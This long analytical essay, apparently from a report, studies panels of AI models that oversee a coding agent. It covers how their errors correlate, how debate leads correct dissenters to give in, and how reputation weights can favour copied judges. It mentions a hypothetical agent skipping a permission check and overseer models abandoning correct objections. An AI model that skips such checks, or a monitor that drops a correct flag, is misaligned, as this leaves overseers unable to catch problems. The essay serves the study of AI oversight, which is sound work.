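The answers counted as correct in the three inference sets are majority votes by people, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. If the human majority is mistaken, or the question has no clear answer, nine sensible judges can all be marked wrong, which raises phi even if they share no blind spot. This probably explains much of the unanimous failure. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third with the most human disagreement and only five from the third with the least. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people had chosen the answer counted as correct.

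Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still provided only 2.67 effective votes. It provided the fewest effective votes on RewardBench, whose labels do not come from this kind of vote.

Kohli also concludes that shared difficulty explains little of the MNLI gap, about 7% when items are sorted into three levels of difficulty and 13.5% with ten. But Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagree, so this control would miss sentence pairs that are obvious to people but may be hard for every language model. For the same reason, I would not read much into the comparison with human panels, which Kohli estimates at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

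 The simulated human voters came from the same 100 people whose majority defined the right answer, which gives them an obvious advantage.

Comparing a panel with the best single judge also puts the panel at a disadvantage, because Kohli could identify the best judge only by grading all nine against the answers. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench, so a company choosing one judge in advance might well pick a worse one. On MNLI, the judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would score on average.

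*SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check labels for online shopping products, and its panel outperformed every individual judge despite having only about 2.6 effective votes. That estimate came from applying Kohli's formula to 21 judge configurations, with a mean phi of 0.36. Phi was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different ones, a much wider gap than Kohli found, so the benefit of mixing families seems to vary by task.

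The available evidence suggests that models newer than Kohli's judges, which date from 2024 and 2025, don't err more independently. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a mean phi of 0.46 on a mix of easier questions and 0.38 on a harder set. However, these models were answering questions rather than judging other models' work. Kohli also warns that the correlation could differ in code review, the task in the running case.

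### Accurate models make similar mistakes

In a much larger study, Kim and colleagues used the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. They also used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions.

When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Two Helm models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

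Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were more accurate. The most important factor depended on the leaderboard. On Hugging Face's, a shared company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared architecture about 8, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added just over 1. On Helm, the same increase in accuracy added more than 5 points and a shared company only 2.

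Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band that came from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Errors in the answer key could explain some of the shared error, but they are probably not the main cause. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so a growing share of their recorded errors may be on questions where the key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one of these, all 37 chose the same answer, and in such cases the test itself could be flawed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which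 had models make rough numerical estimates, flagged 5.5% of its items as possible key errors. Removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may choose an incorrect option because it is close to the truth. Two accurate models could then agree on it even if they shared no training data, but the result for a panel would be just as bad as if shared data had caused the error.

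### When the overseer resembles the model it judges

Overseers may share errors with the agent they watch as well as with each other. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This was partly because better models both scored higher and resembled the judges more, but the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

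Kim and colleagues illustrated the mechanism by grading models against another model's answers. A wrong answer then counts as right whenever the grader made the same mistake. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's own company, and understated the accuracy of models better than the grader. The case is simplified, because real judges do more than compare an answer with their own.

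In the running case, the eight approving overseers may have missed the skipped permission check for the same reason that the agent wrote the line. If so, the ninth overseer may have caught it because it is less like the agent. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, and Goel and colleagues stress that they found a correlation and did not establish its cause.

Shared instructions are another possible cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a decision model called Decider Choice. Language-model judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts on those items, compared with an expected 121 or so. The written grading criteria may have pointed clearly to one answer while the official label gave another, in which case every judge that followed the criteria would have been marked wrong.

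### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

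In Manrique and colleagues' study, majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, though not the best one, and was about ten points more accurate than the average model, which scored 74.6%. Their conclusion that majority voting does not help therefore seems too strong. They are right that shared errors held the vote back, because 15 models with that average accuracy and independent errors would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

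The 98.4% figure does not support Manrique and colleagues' claim that the group "knows" the answer. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Chance success is even more likely when overseers only flag or approve, since at least one of nine random guesses would be right 99.8% of the time.

A better sign of suppressed knowledge is how often the best model, Gemini, was right when the vote was wrong. The two accuracy figures imply that this happened on at least 19 of the 305 questions. Gemini scored far above chance on the whole test, so most of those 19 answers were probably not lucky guesses. But to make use of them, somebody would have had to know in advance to trust Gemini.

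Some of the failures had nothing to do with the models' shared training, and adding more models would not have fixed them. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a 2014 resolution that the prompt did not include, and another concerned a 2024 court ruling that may have been too recent for the models to know. One question had the contradictory answer option "thirty percent (10%)".

Chen's work shows that guessing can hide errors that models share. On 79 difficult science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked for free-text answers, all the models missed the same 10 questions. Those questions had no correct minority to protect, so no way of counting votes could have helped.

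Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to work out how often all the models fail together. Chen tested 67 models on 330 open-ended mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 5.2% of them. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. A company that wants to know how often at least one overseer notices a problem has to count those cases directly.

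### Useful and useless diversity

Since correlated errors weaken a panel, it is tempting to pick the overseers with the lowest phi. This can go badly wrong, because low correlation may only mean that weak judges err in different places. The phi formula can be rearranged to give the chance that two overseers both miss a problem:

p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two weak overseers each miss 40% of bad code changes, and their misses have a phi correlation of 0.1. Then 18.4% of the bad changes get past both. If two stronger overseers each miss 15%, with a phi of 0.5, 8.6% get past both. More than twice as many bad changes get past the weak pair, even though it has more effective votes (1.8 against 1.3) and disagrees on more of the bad changes (43% against 13%).

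Diversity among overseers is useful when one catches problems the others miss, without adding too many false alarms. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) found that skill mattered more than lineage in groups of AI monitors, and that weak monitors seemed diverse largely because they made different mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar result with 15 models from five families that judged whether claims were true. They used a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered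 far more than whether they came from different families.

Even so, the second model was useful, because its disagreements exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. Both models made the remaining mistakes, about 60%, and a company that checked only disagreements would have missed them.

Chen's results suggest that diversity helps mainly among models of similar quality. Across all 455 possible trios from the pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on the harder questions and 2 points less accurate on the easier ones, because weaker models outvoted a stronger one. Combining three different models of similar accuracy beat using three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. The correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same one.

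Different models are less redundant than copies of one model, though they are far from independent. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer every time it was asked. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong in this way, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This is a strict test, because an error counted only if Llama repeated it in every answer, and Llama is also a much larger model. Still, asking Qwen again would have exposed none of these errors, while asking Llama would at least sometimes have produced a different answer.

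## How discussion removes dissent before the vote

Kohli's nine judges never saw one another's answers, so a judge's disagreement at least showed up in the count. Many designers instead let the overseers read one another's verdicts, and often their reasons, before a final vote. These designers hope that an overseer that has found a flaw will convince the rest, but it may change its verdict to match theirs instead.

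### Overseers that answer one after another

Economists have studied a simple version of this problem, in which people decide in turn and see what earlier people chose. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people soon reach a point where it makes sense to copy the others whatever their own information suggests, and called this an *informational cascade*.

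Suppose overseers review a code change one at a time, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Good and bad changes are equally common, and each overseer's own reading of the code is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Overseer 1 reports its own reading. If overseer 2 reads the code differently, the two readings cancel out, and we assume it reports its own. So the first two verdicts reveal what both overseers found. If both approve, overseer 3 should approve even if it reads the code as bad, because two readings outweigh one. Its approval therefore reveals nothing about its own reading, so overseer 4 and every later overseer are in the same position.

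If overseers 1 and 2 disagree, their verdicts cancel and the process starts again with overseers 3 and 4. Each such pair is right together with probability 0.49, wrong together with probability 0.09, and split otherwise. The chance that a long sequence locks into the wrong answer is therefore

0.3² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.09 ÷ 0.58, or about 15.5%

When nine overseers vote without seeing one another's verdicts, the majority is wrong 9.9% of the time. In the 1992 paper's model, undecided people toss a coin, which makes each choice less informative and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 24.7%.

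The tally is also misleading. If nine overseers approve a change in a cascade that began with the first two, the evidence that the change is good is only about 5.4 to 1, compared with about 2,050 to 1 for nine independent approvals. When the first two overseers are wrong, on average about five of the other seven read the code correctly but report the opposite of what they found, without making a mistake in reasoning.

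Bikhchandani and colleagues found that a cascade rests on so few readings that even a small piece of new public information can overturn it. For a code change, that might be a test result. They also noted that it can help to let the least accurate people decide first, since more accurate people later in line are more likely to trust their own information. A third remedy is to share evidence as well as choices. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that if everyone can see earlier people's private information, that information keeps accumulating and the group eventually settles on the right answer. This is a good argument for letting overseers give reasons, although it assumes that their readings are independent.

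AI agents seem prone to herding. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents take turns recommending songs from a list of 48, based on titles and lyrics. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. With all 13 models tested, seeing the counts shifted recommendations away from what agents chose on their own. The average shift was four to nine times as large as in a well-known experiment with human listeners. Human crowds drifted back toward their independent favorites in 15 of 16 trials, while AI crowds did so inconsistently. More capable models herded less. However, songs have no correct answer, and the human experiment used different songs and a different task, so these results are better evidence of copying than of error.

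### Seven judges and one round of debate

Overseers that discuss an item usually start with a blind vote instead of answering one after another. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tracked what happens to disagreement after that vote. Seven models from seven providers, including Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-max, judged whether 600 AI-written programs were correct. Shu determined the correct answers by running each program on a full set of tests. After the blind vote, the judges debated for three rounds. In each round, every judge saw the other six judges' latest verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and decided again. The judges couldn't see each other's names, so none could defer to a particular model.

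The main results cover the 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round:

| Round | Unanimous | 4–3 splits | Verdicts changed | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| Debate 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| Debate 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Debate 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

Almost all the disagreement disappeared in the first round of debate, while accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. Debate corrected the panel's decision on two programs and made no correct decision wrong. But the number of unanimous wrong decisions rose from 8 to 22, because dissenters joined the majority on the other programs the panel got wrong. On a slightly larger set of 323 programs, 96.3% of verdict changes were toward the majority that the judge had seen.

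In one of these cases, which closely resembles the running example, a judge correctly found a bug but then withdrew its objection, explaining, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". The rate at which judges changed their verdicts ranged from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6.

In a smaller test on mathematics problems, one round of debate raised unanimity from 74% to 97%, and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

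### Why the judges converged

It is natural to assume that the judges either persuaded one another or gave in to the majority. To find out, Shu repeated the first round of debate from the same blind verdicts, but changed what the judges saw. The comparison covers 280 programs:

| What each judge saw before deciding again | Unanimous | Share of the full debate's increase |
|---|---|---|
| (Blind vote) | 43% | – |
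| No peers, only a request to look again | 84% | 80% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78% | 69% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 90% | 92% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 94% | 100% |

Judges that took a second look without seeing any arguments or a majority verdict produced 80% of the increase in unanimity, so much of the convergence probably had a cause other than persuasion or conformity. Showing judges their peers' real verdicts without the reasons raised the figure to 92%. Adding the reasons made only 12 more of the 280 panels unanimous. These percentages don't fully separate the causes, because peers may also have influenced judges that would have changed their verdicts anyway.

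The controls also make the 96.3% figure less striking. With only two possible verdicts, any dissenter that changes its verdict joins the majority, even if it hasn't seen the other verdicts. Judges changed 10% to 12% of their verdicts in every condition. Unanimity doubled even without peers, which could hardly have happened unless many of those changes came from dissenters.

Shu also found that when judges were shown random verdicts, 89.5% of their changes followed the random majority, and concluded that judges follow whatever verdicts they are shown. That seems too strong, because each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so about 99% of the majorities shown, excluding ties, were for "correct". Judges that tended to switch to "correct" on a second look would have produced much the same figure. Better evidence of peer influence is that fewer panels were unanimous after judges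 saw random verdicts than after they saw none.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, found similar instability on multiple-choice questions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions, then answered 1,040 disputed ones again under three separate conditions. When the agents reconsidered alone, 37% of their answers changed. The team counted a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing its peers' choices. By this standard, agents conformed on 29.3% of the answers they had kept when alone. Counting every change after agents saw their peers' answers would have given 47%.

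The wording of a request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider. A company could lose some of the dissent among its overseers just by asking each one whether it is sure.

### How much the lost dissent was worth

Shu stresses that the panel had split in the blind vote on two thirds of the programs it got wrong (16 of 24). But it had also split on 60% of all 291 programs, so an engineer who checked every split would have done little better than one who checked programs at random. The majority was wrong on 9% of the split votes and 7% of the unanimous ones, which suggests that the dissent debate removed on these programs was mostly unrelated to whether the majority was wrong.

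Across all 600 blind votes, the majority was wrong more often when the vote was close, on 35% of the 4–3 splits compared with 14.5% of the rest. But 88 of the 98 close votes are missing from the main results, because Shu had to drop a program whenever a judge's response contained no readable verdict, and this happened far more often on disputed code. Of the programs lost in the first round of debate, 31% had been 4–3 splits, compared with 3.7% of those that remained.

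Most of the losses involved Doubao-Seed-1.6. A panel without it converged just as quickly, but still had only 298 usable programs. The experiment therefore shows the effect of debate mainly on easier code, and does not establish how much useful dissent debate removes on harder code. Shu suggests that an unreadable answer may itself be an easy-to-spot sign that a program deserves a closer look.

Shu also tested whether an outside check could correct the panel. The check ran each program on a fifth of its tests, and the result replaced one judge's vote. One replaced vote can change a seven-judge majority only when the split is 4–3. Shu tried replacing each judge in turn on all 291 programs, a total of 2,037 replacements. Eight replacements changed a blind decision, all for the better, but none changed a decision made after debate.

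Those eight changes involved only two programs, so the practical loss was small. Across all 98 4–3 splits in the blind vote, the check improved accuracy by 5.8 points on average, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to 12.6. A stronger method, such as Minority Sentinel, which decides when a minority should overturn a debate's majority, could change even a unanimous decision. But it would still have to identify the wrong decisions, and the votes after three rounds provided no information about which those were.

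### What remains inside a model that gives in

A dissenter that gives in may have been convinced, or may have changed only what it says. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for traces of the original view inside four open models. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model must first work out that the country is Spain. After a model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

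Ni and Zou then examined the model's internal activity as it began its second answer, using a technique that ranks the words the model is poised to produce. They measured how often the original intermediate step ("Spain") ranked in the top 100 and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place. A score near zero means they found no particular trace of the original step. They repeated the test with the first answer hidden from the model.

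| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Trace score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When their first answers were visible, three of the four models still represented the original step while stating the majority's answer. Llama barely did, but the representation appeared when its first answer was hidden. A unanimous debate can therefore overstate how much the models agree.

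Ni and Zou acknowledge that a model can represent a fact without believing it. A model may work out "Spain" only because the question calls for it. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the two Qwen models. When Ni and Zou strengthened the original step in the models' internal activity, the original answer came back in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated place. This had no effect on Gemma or Llama.

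Reading these traces is not yet a good way to recover lost votes. When three copies of a model debated freely, first-round votes based on their internal activity were less accurate than the votes they stated (71% versus 76% for Qwen3.5-4B).

The effect of hiding a model's first answer from it may be more useful in practice. Three of the four models gave in less often when they could see their first answer, and for Qwen3.5-4B the difference was very large. But Llama gave in more often, so a company would need to test its own overseers. The models were answering trivia questions against peers that repeated one sentence and gave no reasons, which is very different from reviewing code.

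### When discussion helps

Discussion could be worth some lost dissent if it made panels more accurate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with simple voting on seven sets of questions, using five copies of one model at a time. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a majority vote without debate 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Most of the gain that people attribute to debate seems to come from having several answers to count. But voting's lead over debate with Qwen depends heavily on one arithmetic test, and on the other six sets voting and Qwen's best form of debate were practically tied.

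Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose an agent's belief works like a tally of A votes, a fraction p of which are for the right answer. It then hears n answers from its peers and adds them to the tally. If the peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent, its expected new belief is

(Ap + np) ÷ (A + n) = p

So debate may move an agent toward or away from the truth, but on average it does neither, a property that makes the process a martingale. The proof assumes that agents only count answers, so it leaves open whether a good argument can help.

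If the proof's assumptions hold, converging before the vote can make a panel less accurate. Five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time produce a majority that is right 84% of the time. If debate makes them unanimous without making each one more accurate, the panel is right only 70% of the time. Shu's panel avoided this loss because its dissenters mostly joined an existing majority.

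Choi and colleagues then changed the debate so that any agent that reached the right answer kept it. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83% instead of 71%, well above the result for voting. The change requires an answer key, and part of the gain must come from preserving lucky guesses. Still, the gain suggests that agents often reach right answers during a discussion and then abandon them.

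In Hao and colleagues' experiment, 295 of the 960 cases of conformity replaced a right answer with a wrong one, 349 did the reverse, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Individual agents were more accurate after full discussion than after reconsidering alone, but the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected 107 majority decisions, made 107 others wrong, and used 57% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

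A single correct peer had little influence. When the team constructed wrong answers for all four of an agent's peers, the agent answered correctly 5.6% of the time. One correct peer raised this to 14.0%, two to 61.2% and three to 89.2%. So discussion may help a panel least when only one of its nine overseers is right.

Telling overseers to resist their peers does not easily solve the problem. When the team prompted the agents most likely to change their answers to be more independent, harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. To improve accuracy, the prompt would have to reach mainly the agents that were already right, which the team could not identify without an answer key.

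The best evidence that debate helps comes from human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of little-known scientific and technological questions. People who read the debates improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy. Discussing the question with one another afterward gave them no further benefit.

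Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review found that debate helps when the debaters can read a text the judge can't see. This fits Dietrich and List's model, in which new evidence can raise a panel's accuracy further than more readings of the same evidence can.

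Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss the debates, after instructing about half of each panel to start from a false belief. The accuracy of seven judges drawn from five models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

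Mixing models also changed which dissenters gave in. On the seven-copy panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On the mixed panels, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, respectively. This is the most encouraging result for discussion among AI overseers, because it suggests that a mixed panel can correct mistaken dissenters while leading fewer correct ones to give in. But the mixed panels were more accurate to begin with, and the judges had different personas as well as different underlying models, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from mixing models. A false belief planted in half the panel may also be easier to correct than a blind spot that most of the panel shares.

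A company can get some of the benefits of discussion without losing the original disagreement if it saves the blind verdicts first. Shu recommends running any outside check at that stage, before the judges take a second look. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that a group may do better if early choices stay hidden until enough people have decided. In the running case, the ninth overseer's flag would stay on record even if that overseer later sided with the other eight, and the company could escalate the change based on that first vote.

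## How reputation weights can turn against the overseer that is right

Saving the blind verdicts keeps the ninth overseer's flag on record, but the company still has to decide how much weight to give it. It could give more weight to overseers that have been right more often. A formula gives the best possible weights if the overseers err independently and the company knows how accurate each one is. Often the company has neither independence nor known accuracy, and the usual substitutes can give the least weight to the overseer that deserves the most.

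### The best weights for independent overseers

Suppose that good and bad code changes are equally common, that a miss costs as much as a false alarm, and that overseer i is right with a known probability pᵢ on either kind of change. Some overseers flag a change and the rest approve it. If the change is bad, everyone who flagged it is right and everyone who approved it is wrong. With independent errors, the probability of this pattern is the product of pᵢ over the first group times the product of (1 − pᵢ) over the second. If the change is good, the roles swap. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds that the change is bad:

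(product of pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over overseers that flag) ÷ (product of pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over overseers that approve)

The panel should flag the change when these odds exceed 1. As Berend and Sapir show in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the rule becomes a weighted vote in which each overseer's weight is

wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

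No other rule is right more often under these assumptions, as Nitzan and Paroush (1982) showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* and Shapley and Grofman (1984) showed in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

With natural logarithms, an overseer that is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, one that is right 70% gets 0.85, and one that is right 90% gets 2.20. One that is right half the time gets 0. An overseer that is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, because its approval is evidence that the change is bad.

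These weights improve the accuracy of the panel from the discussion of Condorcet's theorem, in which one overseer was right 90% of the time and two were each right 60% of the time, but the majority vote was right only 79% of the time. The two weaker overseers now have a combined weight of 0.81 against the third's 2.20, so the panel follows the third and is right 90% of the time.

The case for reputation weights is even clearer when some overseers are useless. Suppose five of nine overseers are right 90% of the time and the other four guess at random. A simple majority of the nine is wrong on about 4.9% of items. Giving the guessers no weight cuts this to 0.9%. Some of the guessers' dissents will be correct, but only by luck, so the company loses nothing by ignoring them.

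Even the best weights rarely let one overseer prevail against eight. If the eight are each right 80% of the time, the ninth can outweigh them only if the odds of its being right are better than 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1. That threshold is reasonable if the eight reached their verdicts independently, but if they share a blind spot, the weighted vote counts the same evidence eight times.

### Scoring overseers without true answers

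The formula needs each overseer's accuracy. An outcome-based score needs true answers, and getting them may take an engineer's time or mean waiting until something breaks. An agreement-based score is much easier to compute because it needs only the votes, and it can work surprisingly well when the overseers' errors are independent.

For example, suppose overseer A is right 90% of the time and overseers B and C are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, A agrees with B on 66% of items (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) and with C equally often, while B and C agree with each other on only 58%. A therefore stands out as the best of the three, even though it often disagrees with the other two. The accuracies can be worked out exactly, because the agreement rate a between two independent overseers satisfies

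2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With three overseers, there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. If the overseers do better than chance, the solution is 90%, 70% and 70%.

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which Kohli tried on the panel of nine, is the standard way to do this with more overseers and with separate error rates for good and bad items. It alternates between guessing the answers and grading the overseers:

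1. Start with a rough probability that each item is bad, such as the share of overseers that flagged it.
2. Treating those probabilities as correct, estimate how common bad items are, how often each overseer flags bad ones and how often it flags good ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is bad, multiplying the evidence from the overseers as if their errors were independent.
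4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Shared errors cause harm in the third step. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, points out that agents built on the same model violate the independence assumption behind both Condorcet's theorem and this method.

### Four copies and one better overseer

Suppose five overseers judge 100 items, half of them good and half bad. Four always vote alike and are right on 70 items. The fifth errs independently of them and is right on 90. The expected results are:

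| | Fifth overseer right | Fifth overseer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four right | 63 | 7 |
| Four wrong | 27 | 3 |

The four always form the majority, so each of them scores 100% for agreement with the majority. The fifth agrees with them on the 63 items that all five get right and the 3 that all five get wrong, so it scores 66%. The score therefore ranks the most accurate overseer last, even though it is right in 27 of the 34 cases (79%) where it disagrees with the others.

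Dawid and Skene's method reaches the same wrong answer. The first step gives the four an 80% chance of being right whenever the fifth disagrees, because four of five overseers voted that way. The second step uses that figure to estimate that the four are each right on 93.2% of items (66 + 0.8 × 34) and the fifth on 72.8% (66 + 0.2 × 34). The third step multiplies the evidence from the four as if they had judged separately, which raises the odds in their favor to about 13,000 to 1. One more round brings the accuracy estimates to almost exactly 100% for the four and 66% for the fifth, where they stay.

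This case is extreme, since real overseers are rarely perfect copies. Kohli's nine judges were not, and the method left that panel about as accurate as simple majority voting did. But the example shows that a more sophisticated analysis of the votes does not necessarily help. Frequent agreement among independent overseers is a sign of accuracy, because only the truth can make their verdicts coincide more often than chance, but copies may agree simply because they are copies.

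Learning the true accuracies does not solve the problem if the company still counts the four separately. Each gets a weight of 0.85, and their total of 3.39 is more than the fifth's 2.20. The panel keeps following the four and is right 70% of the time. If the company counts the four as one voter, their total falls to 0.85, the panel follows the fifth, and its accuracy rises to 90%.

Even if the company knows that the four are copies, it cannot tell from the votes alone which overseer is better. Merging the copies leaves two distinct opinions that agree 66% of the time, which gives one equation for two unknown accuracies. The company therefore needs some true answers as well as a way to identify the copies.

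*The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* identified the best rule for one special class of totally dependent votes. Votes on real panels fall between total dependence and independence, so deciding how much to discount similar overseers is harder than in this example.

### What true answers can guarantee

The strongest theoretical argument for reputation weights comes from the *weighted majority algorithm*, which Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Every overseer starts with a weight of 1, and the panel gives the verdict with more total weight behind it. After each verdict, the true answer arrives and the algorithm halves the weight of every overseer that was wrong.

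Let n be the number of overseers, m the number of mistakes the best one makes, and M the number the panel makes. Then, whatever the items are,

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at n. Whenever the panel is wrong, at least half the total weight is on the wrong side. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M panel mistakes the total is at most n × (3/4)ᴹ. The best overseer's weight after m mistakes of its own is (1/2)ᵐ, which cannot exceed the total. Solving (1/2)ᵐ ≤ n × (3/4)ᴹ for M gives the bound.

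The proof doesn't require overseers to err independently. In the example with four copies, the copies start with four times the fifth overseer's weight, but the fifth overtakes them once it has made three fewer mistakes. This takes 15 items on average, because the gap grows by an average of 0.2 mistakes per item. The algorithm doesn't need to detect that the four are copies, because weights shrink exponentially with the number of mistakes, so a better record soon outweighs any advantage in numbers.

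With five overseers, the best of which makes 10 mistakes, the bound guarantees that the panel makes at most 29. The copies make 30, so the company is guaranteed only a tiny improvement, though it would probably get a large one.

All of this depends on the learner receiving the correct label after each prediction and before it updates, as it does in the setting that UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 2* describes. Suppose that a company without correct labels uses the panel's own verdict instead. The panel then never counts as wrong. The four copies keep their full weight, and each of the 34 disagreements halves the fifth overseer's weight. The fifth overseer ends with about one 17-billionth of its starting weight, even though it was right in 27 of those 34 disagreements. The inequality still holds, but M and m now count disagreements with the panel instead of mistakes, so it doesn't limit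 how often the panel is wrong.

A company can end up using consensus feedback without meaning to. Suppose it investigates every change that the panel flags and none that the panel approves. Among 100 bad changes, the four copies catch the same 50, and the fifth overseer, erring independently, catches 90. For simplicity, no overseer ever flags a good change. The panel flags only the 50 changes that the copies caught, so the copies are recorded as right all 50 times and the fifth overseer only 45 times. The company never checks the other 45 bad changes that the fifth overseer caught, because the panel approved them over its objection.

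Every entry in that record is a true outcome that an engineer confirmed, but the record still ranks the overseers in the wrong order. Having engineers check a random sample of approved changes would correct the ranking, but they would spend most of that time on changes that turn out to be fine.

### Accuracy rewards silence

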